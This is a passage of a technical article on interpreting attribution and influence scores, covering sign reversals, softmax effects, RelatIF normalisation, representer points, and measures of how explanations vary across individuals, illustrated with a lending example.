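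Both scores are correct. If the lender reports only "income: −1", the applicant might conclude that earning more would hurt her, when one more standard deviation of income would raise her logit by 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) identifies misreadings in published work, including the belief that a feature's score equals the effect of raising the feature by one unit. Here that belief would give the wrong size and sign.

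The sign of a contribution can also change with the baseline, as the applicant's income score did under integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that switching the baseline from zero to the average can reverse the sign for most features. They argue that this is correct behaviour, because each baseline corresponds to a different question, and that it becomes a fault only if the researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents one result as the definitive explanation.

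Even with a fixed method and model, a feature can have different signs for different people. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined explanations of credit risk and calculated how often each feature had its most common sign:

| Feature | Applicants for whom it had its usual sign |
|---|---|
| Loan as a share of income | 79% |
| Loan grade | 76% |
| Renting a home | 63% |
| Loan amount | 59% |
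| Income | 53% |

Income affected the model's output more than any other feature, but the direction of its effect was nearly random. This is partly legitimate, because in this model income raised the risk when the loan was large and lowered it otherwise. "Income raised this applicant's risk" can therefore be true of one applicant and false of the next. The system under study discarded the signs of the scores and averaged their sizes before a language model wrote the explanations. The language model therefore had no information about how reliable a direction was, but still had to write that a factor raised or lowered the risk.

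### More than two classes

With several classes, a feature can raise a class's logit and lower its probability. Suppose a model has three classes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a feature has a weight of 1 for the first class, 3 for the second and 0 for the third. Raising the feature raises the first class's logit. But the softmax function compares each logit with the others, and the rate at which the logarithm of a class's probability changes is its own weight minus the average weight of all classes, weighted by their probabilities:

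$$\frac{\partial \log p_1}{\partial x}=1-(0.6\times1+0.3\times3+0.1\times0)=1-1.5=-0.5$$

If the feature rises by a full unit, the first class falls from 60% to 21% and the second rises from 30% to 78%. The sign of the feature's score for the first class depends on the target:

| Target | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Logit of the first class | +1 |
| Logarithm of its probability | −0.5 |
| Its logit minus the second class's | −2 |
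| Its logit minus the third class's | +1 |

By the same arithmetic, a training example whose extra weight shifts the three logits in these proportions would raise the first class's logit and also increase the loss on that class. This is one reason Li and colleagues got different rankings from the two targets.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, prove the general case. Let $\xi_k$ be the amount that the presence of a feature adds to the logit of class $k$. The feature raises the logit of class $y$ but lowers its probability if

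$$1<e^{\xi_y}<\mathbb{E}_{k\neq y}\left[e^{\xi_k}\right]$$

where the average over the other classes uses their probabilities without the feature. The feature does add to the class's logit, but it adds more to the competition.

A part of the input that belongs to the predicted object can have a negative score. A handwritten 7 contains a stroke that could be a 1, and in images shown by Cai and colleagues, integrated gradients gives negative scores to pixels in a 7 that form the shape of a 1. To test how informative such pixels are, they removed the 90% of pixels with the highest scores from every image and retrained the network on the rest, which included the negative pixels. Its accuracy was 97%, compared with 79% when they removed pixels at random. When they instead kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, the accuracy was 99%.

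The stroke stays in pictures of 7s, where its score is negative, and disappears from pictures of 1s, where its score is positive, so after the removal its presence indicates a 7. The 97% therefore doesn't mean that negative pixels are good evidence for their class in ordinary images. Cai and colleagues prove that removal can make a feature misleading in this way whenever two classes share it. Their result explains why popular attribution methods had done no better than chance on a well-known test that removes the highest-scoring features and retrains the model. It also means that a negative score can indicate that a feature is evidence for a rival class without implying that it is irrelevant to its own.

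*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) points out that researchers who check whether an explanation highlights the right object often square the scores first, which makes counter-evidence count as support. It proposes a measure that rewards positive scores inside the region an expert has marked and negative scores outside it. This measure takes the sign into account, but it would penalise a correct explanation of the 7, because that explanation has negative scores on the digit itself.

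### Checking the signs

Han and colleagues checked the signs of influence scores by removing training examples and retraining. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 sentences from film reviews, which it had to classify as positive or negative, and separately on 10,000 sentence pairs, for which it had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data and measured the average change in the model's confidence in its original prediction, using five random starting points:

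| Training examples removed | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive scores | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Most negative scores | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Scores nearest zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

Positive scores passed this test clearly. The evidence for negative scores is weaker. Removing the examples with negative scores made little difference, and for the sentence pairs the result is not much larger than the spread between runs. Because the test removed 1,000 examples at a time, it doesn't establish that the sign of any single score was right.

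Han and colleagues next compared influence scores with signed word scores for the test inputs, calculated as gradient times input. If the two methods agree, a word that strongly supports a prediction should also appear in the training examples that support it. They took the most positive, most negative and median word in each test input, and looked up the influence of the training examples containing that word. They included only examples with the predicted label, since a word's effect in an example with the other label is indirect. This avoids the problem of support by contrast, but limits the comparison to part of the explanation.

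For film reviews, training examples that contained the most positive word did have higher influence. For sentence pairs, the relationship was reversed. A second comparison had a similar outcome. When they deleted one word from the test input and recomputed the influence scores, this share of the top 0.1% of training examples stayed the same:

| Word deleted | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
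| Most positive | 65% | 46% |
| Median | 84% | 79% |
| Most negative | 76% | 33% |

For film reviews, deleting the strongest supporting word changed the list most, as expected, but for sentence pairs, deleting the strongest opposing word had the largest effect. Han and colleagues suggest that single words are the wrong unit for sentence pairs, because the answer depends on how the words of the two sentences relate. A word like "not" can be counter-evidence in one pair and decisive support in another. The comparison used only 50 film reviews and 30 sentence pairs, and it can't show which method was wrong.

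A trait can also matter to a prediction without having a positive or negative sign. When Han and colleagues tested sentence pairs from HANS, the dataset with complete word overlap, training pairs with high overlap were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful examples. They therefore fitted a curve to the relation between influence and overlap, with a coefficient that is large if overlap is concentrated at both extremes of influence. The coefficient averaged 0.0033 for HANS pairs, whether the model had predicted that the second sentence follows or that it doesn't, and 0.0007 for 50 ordinary pairs. When they added "not" to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.0031 to 0.0005, while the one for negation rose from −0.0011 to 0.0003. They caution that finding a trait among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model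 exploited it.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the internal features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model and compared the scores with the effects of intervening on those features. SHAP was better at identifying the direction of a feature's effect than at finding which features had an effect. In one part of the study, scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. So if three methods all give a feature a positive score, they may share the same error.

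An input can have a positive score for a class even when the model chooses the other class. *TRACE* (2026) tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about sounds. It used Shapley values for the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" to score the sound that each question was about. For questions on the order of sounds, the average score was positive when the model answered "yes", rightly or wrongly, and negative when it answered "no". But when a sound was present and the model wrongly denied it, the score fell from 0.42 to 0.10 and stayed positive, so the sound still counted towards "yes" but something else outweighed it. Overall, when the correct answer was "no", the average was slightly positive, and only two of the five models had the expected negative sign.

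### Weight of evidence

A stricter way to say that something counts for a class comes from statistics. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, base explanations on the *weight of evidence*, which compares how probable the evidence $e$ is under a hypothesis $h$ and under a named alternative $h'$:

$$\text{woe}(h/h':e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid h')}$$

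A positive value means the evidence favours $h$ over $h'$. By Bayes' rule, adding the weight of evidence to the log odds before seeing the evidence gives the log odds afterwards. For example, if a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, its weight of evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.7, and a fever doubles the odds of flu.

Keeping the earlier odds separate can change the sign of an explanation. Suppose that 90% of the lender's borrowers repay, so the odds before seeing the applicant's form are 9 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.2. The model gives her an 82% chance of repaying, and the logarithm of those odds is her logit gap of 1.5. The weight of evidence of her whole form is therefore 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7. Her form halves the odds of repayment, even though the model predicts that she will repay. If only half of all borrowers repaid, the same prediction would give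 her form a weight of +1.5, which is strongly in her favour.

When there are many classes, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule them out in steps. An explanation of a diagnosis might first give the evidence for viral diseases over bacterial ones, then for flu over other viral diseases. A fever's score could have a different sign at each step, but a reader can tell which group each sign favors because each step compares two stated groups.

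The weight of evidence also splits into one part per feature, but each part is conditional on the features that came before it. If two entries on a form always agree, whichever comes second has a weight of zero. The method also requires the probability of a feature's value within each class, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide, so someone has to estimate it. Most of the ten machine learning practitioners interviewed could use the explanations successfully, though some struggled with the idea of class probabilities before any evidence is considered.

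Influence scores always add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss, so counting the positive and negative scores, or comparing their totals, can't show why the model predicted one class over another. Weights of evidence are different because their total is the change in the odds, which shows which class the evidence favours.

### What a signed score must state

To interpret a sign, a reader needs to know the target, the class it is compared with and the baseline. In a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state the target (a logit, a probability, a loss or something else), the baseline, and whether they kept the scores signed, took absolute values or clipped them. The three-class example is a reason to add the comparison class, which the checklist omits.

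*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) states the comparison explicitly, explaining a language model's errors by scoring how much each input token contributed to the model's preference for the wrong token over a particular alternative. On three of four benchmarks, these scores were enough to reveal a cause in most cases. Many errors on mathematics problems remained unexplained, so stating the comparison clearly doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

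For the applicant, "income: −0.5" could become "Compared with an income of 60,000, your income lowers the logit of 'repay' relative to 'default' by 0.5." A training example has no baseline value, so its explanation must instead state the change to the example's weight, along with the example's label. It could read, "This borrower defaulted. If he had counted slightly more in training, your estimated probability of repaying, rather than defaulting, would have been higher." The applicant may find it odd that a default helped her, but the label would keep her from mistaking him for a borrower who repaid.

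## Why the same training examples explain many predictions

Suppose the lender refuses two applicants, one with a low income and one with several missed payments, and sends each a list of influential borrowers. Both lists might start with the same man, who had a high income and no missed payments but defaulted. Influence functions often produce overlapping lists. Even when the scores are accurate, neither applicant learns what was particular to her case.

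### Global and local influence

The influence score combines the gradient of the test loss with the shift in the parameters that a training example causes when it gains weight. Writing $s_i=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ for this shift, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=\|\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\|\cdot\|s_i\|\cdot\cos\varphi_i$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the shift and the test gradient. The length of the test gradient is the same for every training example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The length of the shift is the same for every test input. Only the angle depends on both. Barshan and colleagues distinguish a training example's global influence, which is its effect on the whole model, from its local influence on one prediction.

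A training example that shifts the model's parameters very far gets a large score, positive or negative, for almost any test input. Suppose a model has two parameters, and an outlier shifts them ten times as far as any other training example does. The outlier then has the largest score in absolute value unless its shift is within about six degrees of a right angle to the test gradient, so it tops the list for at least about 94% of the possible directions of that gradient. In a two-dimensional illustration by Barshan and colleagues, only six high-loss examples topped the lists for all possible test inputs.

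Shifts are long for examples with a high loss and in directions where the training loss is flat. Typical examples tend to have short shifts. As *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains, their gradients point in directions of high curvature, so they mainly influence test inputs that resemble them.

A large change in the parameters doesn't always affect many predictions. Including the only borrower with a foreign address in the training data moved one parameter from 0 to −2, but didn't change the predictions for applicants with domestic addresses. "Global influence" can therefore mean either a large change in the parameters or a large change in the model's predictions.

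### Limiting the change to the model

Barshan and colleagues' method, RelatIF, has a version for each meaning. Both start from a constrained question: if the change to the model must stay within a fixed limit, which training example could change the test loss the most by gaining or losing weight? With a limit $\delta$ on the change in the parameters, the question is

$$\arg\max_i\;\max_{\epsilon}\;\left|L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{i,\epsilon})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat\theta_{i,\epsilon}-\hat\theta\|\le\delta$$

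where $\hat\theta_{i,\epsilon}$ is the model after example $i$ gains weight $\epsilon$. To first order, the parameters move by $\epsilon s_i$, so the limit allows $|\epsilon|$ to reach $\delta/\|s_i\|$. The test loss then changes by $\delta\,|\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})|/\|s_i\|$. Since $\delta$ is the same for all examples, we can rank them by the size of their *θ-relative influence*:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})}{\|H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)\|}$$

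The other version limits the expected squared change in the loss, with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The same steps lead to the *ℓ-relative influence*:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)}}$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian when the model's probabilities are accurate. $F$ also replaces the Hessian in the numerator. The denominator is the square root of the size of the example's influence on its own loss.

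Dividing by $\|s_i\|$ removes the length of the shift from the score, so θ-relative influence ranks examples by the cosine of the angle $\varphi_i$. ℓ-relative influence is also a cosine, but with lengths and angles measured using $F^{-1}$. Neither division changes a score's sign, so the same examples count as helpful.

The two versions can still treat the same borrower differently. Take the earlier example of 100 borrowers with a predicted probability of 0.5, where the common feature has a curvature of 0.25 and the rare one 0.005. Borrower A has only the common feature and borrower B has both. Treating the features separately, A's shift has a length of 2 and B's a length of about 100. The sizes of their scores are:

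| Score | A, for an applicant without the rare feature | B, for the same applicant | A, for an applicant with the rare feature | B, for the same applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 |
| θ-relative | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| ℓ-relative | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.14 |

For an applicant who shares the rare feature, B is clearly the more relevant borrower, but θ-relative influence gives A and B almost the same score. ℓ-relative influence keeps B's score well above A's, because changing the rare feature's parameter affects few predictions. On handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues found that the two versions returned similar-looking images.

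RelatIF takes more computation than ordinary influence functions because its denominator requires a product with the inverse Hessian for every training example, not just for each test input. For larger models, Barshan and colleagues compute the denominators in advance with a simplified Hessian.

### How the lists change

The researchers compared the methods on a logistic regression for MNIST digits and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the most helpful training images, then counted how many different images appeared across all the lists. They also recorded the average probability the model gave to the listed images' own labels.

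| Model | Method | Different images, top 1 | Different images, top 5 | Average probability, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Influence functions | 2,704 | 4,984 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | θ-relative | 8,582 | 29,317 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | ℓ-relative | 8,776 | 30,431 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence functions | 2,279 | 4,869 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | θ-relative | 8,264 | 26,381 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ-relative | 8,336 | 26,550 | 0.92 |

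RelatIF's lists overlap far less and contain fewer images that the model fits badly. But less overlap doesn't make a list relevant. Picking five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random for each test image would give about 31,600 different images in total, more than either version of RelatIF gives.

Retraining gives better evidence that the images matter. For 100 random test images, Barshan and colleagues removed the most helpful training image and retrained the MNIST model from the same random seed:

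| How they chose the image | Change in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column combines the changes across the whole training set. The images RelatIF chose had about 80% of the effect on the test image that those chosen by ordinary influence functions had, and about a tenth of the effect on the model. The standard errors for the test loss are around 0.0025, so the difference in test loss between the two methods may be due to chance. Barshan and colleagues also divided the change in test loss by the change in parameters for each test image. The average ratio was 0.46 for θ-relative influence and 0.31 for influence functions, with standard errors of about 0.2.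 RelatIF clearly finds images with less global influence, but its advantage on this ratio, which it is designed to maximise, is uncertain. Barshan and colleagues did not repeat the retraining test on the convolutional network.

The difference is clearer in a third model, a recurrent network that read surnames letter by letter and predicted which of 18 languages they came from. For the Russian surname "Vasyukov", influence functions returned names such as "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", which are also Russian but had all been misclassified by the model as Japanese. RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov", "Tzarakov" and others ending in "kov". A reader can guess from the RelatIF list that the ending mattered, whereas the other list mostly shows which Russian names are hard for the model to classify. Similarly, when the CIFAR-10 network mistook a red truck for a car, RelatIF returned red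 cars of a similar shape.

RelatIF does more than find training images with similar pixels. On CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the training examples it selected were among the test image's nearest neighbours, although on MNIST the figure was 26% to 35%.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared RelatIF with other scores in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. One test checked whether the top training example had the class the model predicted for the test input. In another, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the test input.

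| Score | Same predicted class | Same original class within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | 78% | 66% |
| Product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

The test on merged classes is more informative, because the training labels don't reveal the original classes. Normalising the gradients improved the results considerably in both tests. But Hanawa and colleagues designed these tests to measure whether an explanation looks plausible to a user, so an image of a dog would count as a failure even if it really helped the model recognise a fish.

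### Representer points and fixed rankings

A related method has a more extreme form of the same problem. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a network's logits into one contribution per training example. They consider only the final layer, which multiplies an input's internal representation $f$ by a matrix of weights. If training includes a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of these weights and has reached a point where the gradient is zero, the weights are a sum over the training examples. The logits for a test input are then

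$$\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,f_i^{\top}f_{\text{test}},\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial(\text{logits of }x_i)}$$

Each term is a representer value. A training example with a positive value for a class raises that class's logit, and one with a negative value lowers it. For example, in the earlier regression with a penalty, one training example accounted for the entire prediction of 2.4. Its $\alpha$ was its residual of 0.4, and the product of its features with those of the test input was 6.

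The weight $\alpha_i$ does not depend on the test input. If the weights vary by a much larger factor than the similarities $f_i^{\top}f_{\text{test}}$, the weights largely determine the ranking. Suppose the similarities range from 80 to 100 and the weights from 0.01 to 0.9. A training example with a weight of 0.9 will then outrank one with a weight of 0.5 for every test input whose similarities fall in that range.

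Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found this pattern in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Four test images with the same predicted class had the same top three training images, in the same order. Such a list explains the class rather than the individual prediction. The lists also depended on the penalty, and for one test image, four penalty settings produced three different top examples. Since most networks don't have exactly the right penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with one, so their method explains a slightly different model from the original.

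Sui and colleagues remove the need for a penalty by starting from parameters close to the trained ones. They take one step that raises the training loss, to parameters $\Theta^*$, and approximate the way back with the Hessian:

$$\Theta^{\dagger}\approx\Theta^*-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\Theta^*)$$

Here $\Theta^{\dagger}$ is the trained final layer. Multiplying both sides by the test input's representation again gives one contribution per training example, but the weights now include the inverse Hessian. With this correction, the same four test images had different lists from one another, though two images still shared their top example. Changing the step size hardly affected the lists.

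The repaired lists closely resemble those from influence functions, which also use the inverse Hessian. This resemblance is a reason for caution because influence functions also have an overlap problem. Sui and colleagues demonstrated the repair on a few test inputs and did not count how many different training examples appeared in the lists across a whole test set.

Methods that don't use gradients can also select overlapping sets of training examples for different predictions. In *Longitudinal Distance*, Weber, Goel and colleagues (2021) match a test input with the training examples that the network most often put in the same class as that input during training. They acknowledge that the resulting sets overlap, which is unsurprising because many examples of a class can tie for the most matches.

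### Gradient cosine

A simpler remedy than RelatIF is the score that Bacha and George used for images, the cosine of the two gradients without the Hessian. Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, use this score because a few outliers might otherwise dominate the explanations of many inputs:

$$\frac{\nabla L(z_i,\theta)^{\top}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)}{\|\nabla L(z_i,\theta)\|\,\|\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\|}$$

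In one experiment, Han and Tsvetkov fine-tuned BERT to tell short sentences from long ones. Each sentence began with a marker, A or B, which matched the length 90% of the time. For a typical long sentence, long training sentences with the same marker had influence scores 0.15 higher on average than those with the other marker. Han and Tsvetkov took this as a sign that the model relied on the marker. Influence tuning trains the model further to reduce this difference.

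They also derive a special case in which the cosine ignores how badly the model fitted the training example. It compares two examples with the same label, using only the final-layer weights for that label. Each gradient is the example's internal representation times $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the label. Dividing by the gradient's length cancels this factor, so the score is just the cosine between the two representations.

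Normalising can also reveal influential examples that would otherwise score low because their loss is low. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, point out that if an attacker plants a group of similar examples, training on the group can make the model fit all of them well. Their gradients are then short and their scores low, although together they determine the prediction. Rescaling each gradient to length one removes this disadvantage.

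Researchers still use both kinds of normalisation with language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) follows RelatIF to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a method for selecting training data that uses the cosine to keep long answers from dominating.

### Overlap that normalising does not remove

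Overlap also has causes other than long gradients. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned four music-generating models on 30,000 ten-second clips and scored every clip for each of 480 generated pieces. They put the scores for each piece on a common scale, then averaged each clip's scores over all the pieces to get its global score. In one model, global scores accounted for 10.6% of the variation in the scores, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. Switching from the product of gradients to the cosine left the share at 10.6%. In another model, the switch lowered it from 36.0% to 35.9%.

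The clips' global scores had little relation to the lengths of their gradients. The gradients of the generated pieces partly pointed in the same direction, so a clip whose gradient also points that way gets a fairly high score for every piece, whatever the length of its gradient. Methods that take curvature into account reduced the global share, in the first model to between 1.9% and 5.9%. These results are consistent with those for image classifiers, where high-loss outliers did dominate the lists, but they mean that anyone who normalises should check whether the overlap has gone.

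To test whether the global scores reflected a real effect, Han, Liu and colleagues also removed the 3,000 clips that scored highest and fine-tuned the models again. In all four models, this made the generated pieces less probable than removing 3,000 random clips did, so the shared part of the scores was not just an artefact of the method.

They propose separating this part instead of discarding it. They split each score into a global part, a part shared by a group of similar outputs, and a remainder specific to one output. The remainder depends on how the outputs are grouped. For the three methods without curvature, grouping the pieces by their scores instead of by genre replaced about half of the 50 clips with the highest specific scores. For the lender, too, the borrowers specific to an applicant could depend on whether it compares her with all applicants or only with those it refused.

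### What normalising discards

The income model, which predicts one number for five people, shows how much information can be lost. It predicts 40 thousand, and the test input is a sixth person, who earns 50 thousand.

| Income of training example | Influence score | θ-relative score | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +200 | +10 | 45 |
| 30 | +100 | +10 | 42.5 |
| 30 | +100 | +10 | 42.5 |
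| 40 | 0 | undefined | 40 |
| 80 | −400 | −10 | 30 |

With only one parameter, each shift is either up or down, so the cosine is 1 or −1 for every example that has an effect. Normalising therefore gives all these examples scores of the same size, even though removing the top earner changes the prediction four times as much as removing a person who earns 30 thousand.

Two past borrowers' forms matched the applicant's, and one of the two had defaulted. The defaulter's influence was several times as large as the other borrower's, but their normalised scores differ only in sign.

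Dividing by a very small number causes a further problem. If the model gave a borrower's label a probability of 99.9%, his gradient is tiny, but his cosine can still be close to 1. To move the parameters equally far, his weight would have to change 180 times as much as that of a borrower with similar features whose label had a probability of 82%. Removing him only reduces his weight to zero, so the top borrower on a normalised list could be one whose removal would change almost nothing. In Barshan and colleagues' retraining test, the chosen images did have a substantial effect on average, but the test covered only one simple model.

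Normalising can also make short texts look important. Sindlinger and colleagues found verbless fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", among their most influential sentences, and they attribute this to normalising.

Instead of removing the whole length, one can remove only the part that depends on how well the model fits an example. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that for a label with probability $p$,

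$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Using the log-odds loss removes the factor $1-p$, but an example with unusual features can still have a large gradient. One paper tested this loss on a language model fine-tuned on invented facts, so that the documents that had taught it each fact were known. With a plain product of gradients, switching to the log-odds loss raised the share of these documents that the method ranked highly enough from 1% to 35%. The share reached 100% when the method also averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The test was mainly meant to address the near-zero gradients of tokens the model predicts confidently, so it doesn't measure whether the new loss reduces overlap between the training examples selected for different test inputs.

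*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them, which is another way to avoid rewarding label errors.

A developer looking for mislabelled records may still want the outliers, and Barshan and colleagues accept that a data scientist may want both the normalised and unnormalised rankings. An applicant might want both too, because if a single wrong record lowered her score and her neighbour's, the normalised ranking could omit the record they have most reason to contest.

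## How to test whether explanations differ usefully between individuals

Instance sensitivity is the degree to which explanations differ between individuals. If the lender's model predicts the same class for two applicants, any difference between the influential borrowers listed in their explanations must come from the applicants themselves. Picking borrowers at random would also give the applicants different lists, so a difference is useful only if it reflects how the model treats them.

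### What changes and what stays fixed

Researchers also test three other properties of explanations. A method can do well on any of them while giving every individual the same explanation.

| Property | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instance sensitivity | The individual | The class and the model |
| Class sensitivity | The class asked about | The individual and the model |
| Sensitivity to the model's weights | The model | The individual and the class |
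| Robustness | The input, by a tiny amount | The prediction and the model |

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, test *class sensitivity* for feature attributions. They start from a noise image and add two small patches, each optimised to raise a trained network's score for one class while leaving the score for the other class alone. The attribution should move from patch $a$ to patch $b$ when the question changes from class $a$ to class $b$. With $S_a$ and $S_b$ for the two attribution maps, they compute

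$$\frac{\sum_{a\cup b}\min(S_a,S_b)}{\sum_{a}S_a+\sum_{b}S_b}$$

where the sums run over the pixels of the patches. The result is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if the attribution moves completely. It was 0.93 for a method called FullGrad, 0.34 for integrated gradients, 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.04 for extremal perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. When the image contained only one patch, however, extremal perturbation tended to highlight it for both classes, and Grad-CAM did best.

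Influence scores in a two-class model always respond to the class, since every sign reverses, but this happens for every applicant alike.

Hanawa and colleagues test *sensitivity to the model's weights* by scoring the training examples twice, once with the trained model and once with random weights. The rank correlation between the scores should be near zero, since an explanation that training doesn't affect can't show what the model learned. Influence functions pass this test, but it doesn't measure whether explanations differ between individuals. A method that listed the same ten borrowers for every applicant would also pass if it listed ten others for a different model.

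For *robustness*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in an explanation $\Phi$ when the input $x$ moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

They point out that the best possible explanation by this measure is a constant one, which contains no information, so they recommend smoothing an explanation only moderately, by averaging it over nearby inputs. In most of their experiments, this smoothing also made the explanation more accurate. Nielsen and colleagues add that an explanation should change substantially when slightly altering the input flips the decision. Robustness and instance sensitivity are compatible, because a robust method can give almost the same list to two applicants whose incomes differ by a pound and very different lists to two applicants with different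 histories.

### Three measures and a worked example

Suppose the lender trains its model twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and each time scores the influence of four borrowers on the predictions for four applicants. The model predicts default for Ana and Ben and repayment for Cleo and Dan. The table shows the sizes of the scores, which differ between the two runs only for borrower S.

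| Borrower | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| R | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| S, first run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| S, second run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the *number of different training examples* in all the top-$k$ lists together, which is what the RelatIF researchers counted. If $L_k(t)$ is the list for test input $t$, this number is

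$$D_k=\Big|\bigcup_{t}L_k(t)\Big|$$

Let $D_k$ be the number of different training examples in the top-$k$ lists for $m$ test inputs. If the lists were drawn at random from $n$ training examples, they would contain about $n\left(1-(1-k/n)^m\right)$ different examples. In the first run, P is first and S is second in all four lists, so $D_1=1$ and $D_2=2$, compared with 2.7 and 3.8 for random lists. In the second run, $D_2$ is 3.

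The *average rank correlation* between individuals uses the whole ranking:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{s<t}\rho(s,t)$$

where $\rho(s,t)$ is the Spearman correlation between the rankings for test inputs $s$ and $t$. In each run, the average is 0.9. For comparison, the correlation between Ana's ranking in the first run and her ranking in the second is only 0.4. Retraining the model would change her explanation more than swapping her for another applicant.

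The *shares of variance* show where the differences come from. For one borrower, let $I_{t,r}$ be the score for test input $t$ in run $r$ of $R$ runs, and let a bar denote an average. The variance of his scores is then exactly

$$\frac1m\sum_t(\bar I_{c(t)}-\bar I)^2+\frac1m\sum_t(\bar I_t-\bar I_{c(t)})^2+\frac1{mR}\sum_{t,r}(I_{t,r}-\bar I_t)^2$$

where $c(t)$ is the class of $t$. The first term is the variance between classes, the second is the variance between individuals of the same class, and the third is the variance between training runs. Borrower Q contributes 4 to the first term, R contributes 4 to the second and S contributes 16 to the third. P contributes nothing, because his score is the same for everyone. Only a sixth of the variance therefore lies between individuals of the same class, and two thirds lies between runs.

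A lender that trained its model only once could not calculate the third term, so any noise that affected applicants differently would look like a difference between individuals. Averaging over several runs does not remove all the noise, so the share for individuals still tends to be too high unless the lender corrects for this noise.

### Correct lists that agree and empty lists that differ

In the model that predicts an income of 40 thousand for everybody, the influence scores of the five training examples are +200, +100, +100, 0 and −400 for a person who earns 50 thousand. The scores are six times as large for a person who earns 100 thousand, and their signs are reversed for a person who earns 30 thousand. The top earner in the training set has the largest score in absolute value for every test input whose gradient is not zero.

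Giving everyone the same ranking is correct here, because the model makes the same prediction for everyone and removing the top earner changes that prediction the most. A method that produced different rankings for different people would be wrong about this model.

Random scores, by contrast, would differ greatly between individuals. The lists would overlap no more than expected by chance, and the average rank correlation would be close to zero. If we generated each applicant's scores from her name, they would even stay the same between training runs, so almost all the variance would be between individuals. None of the three measures can show that these scores are meaningless, because none compares the scores with what the model does.

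### The class average as a baseline

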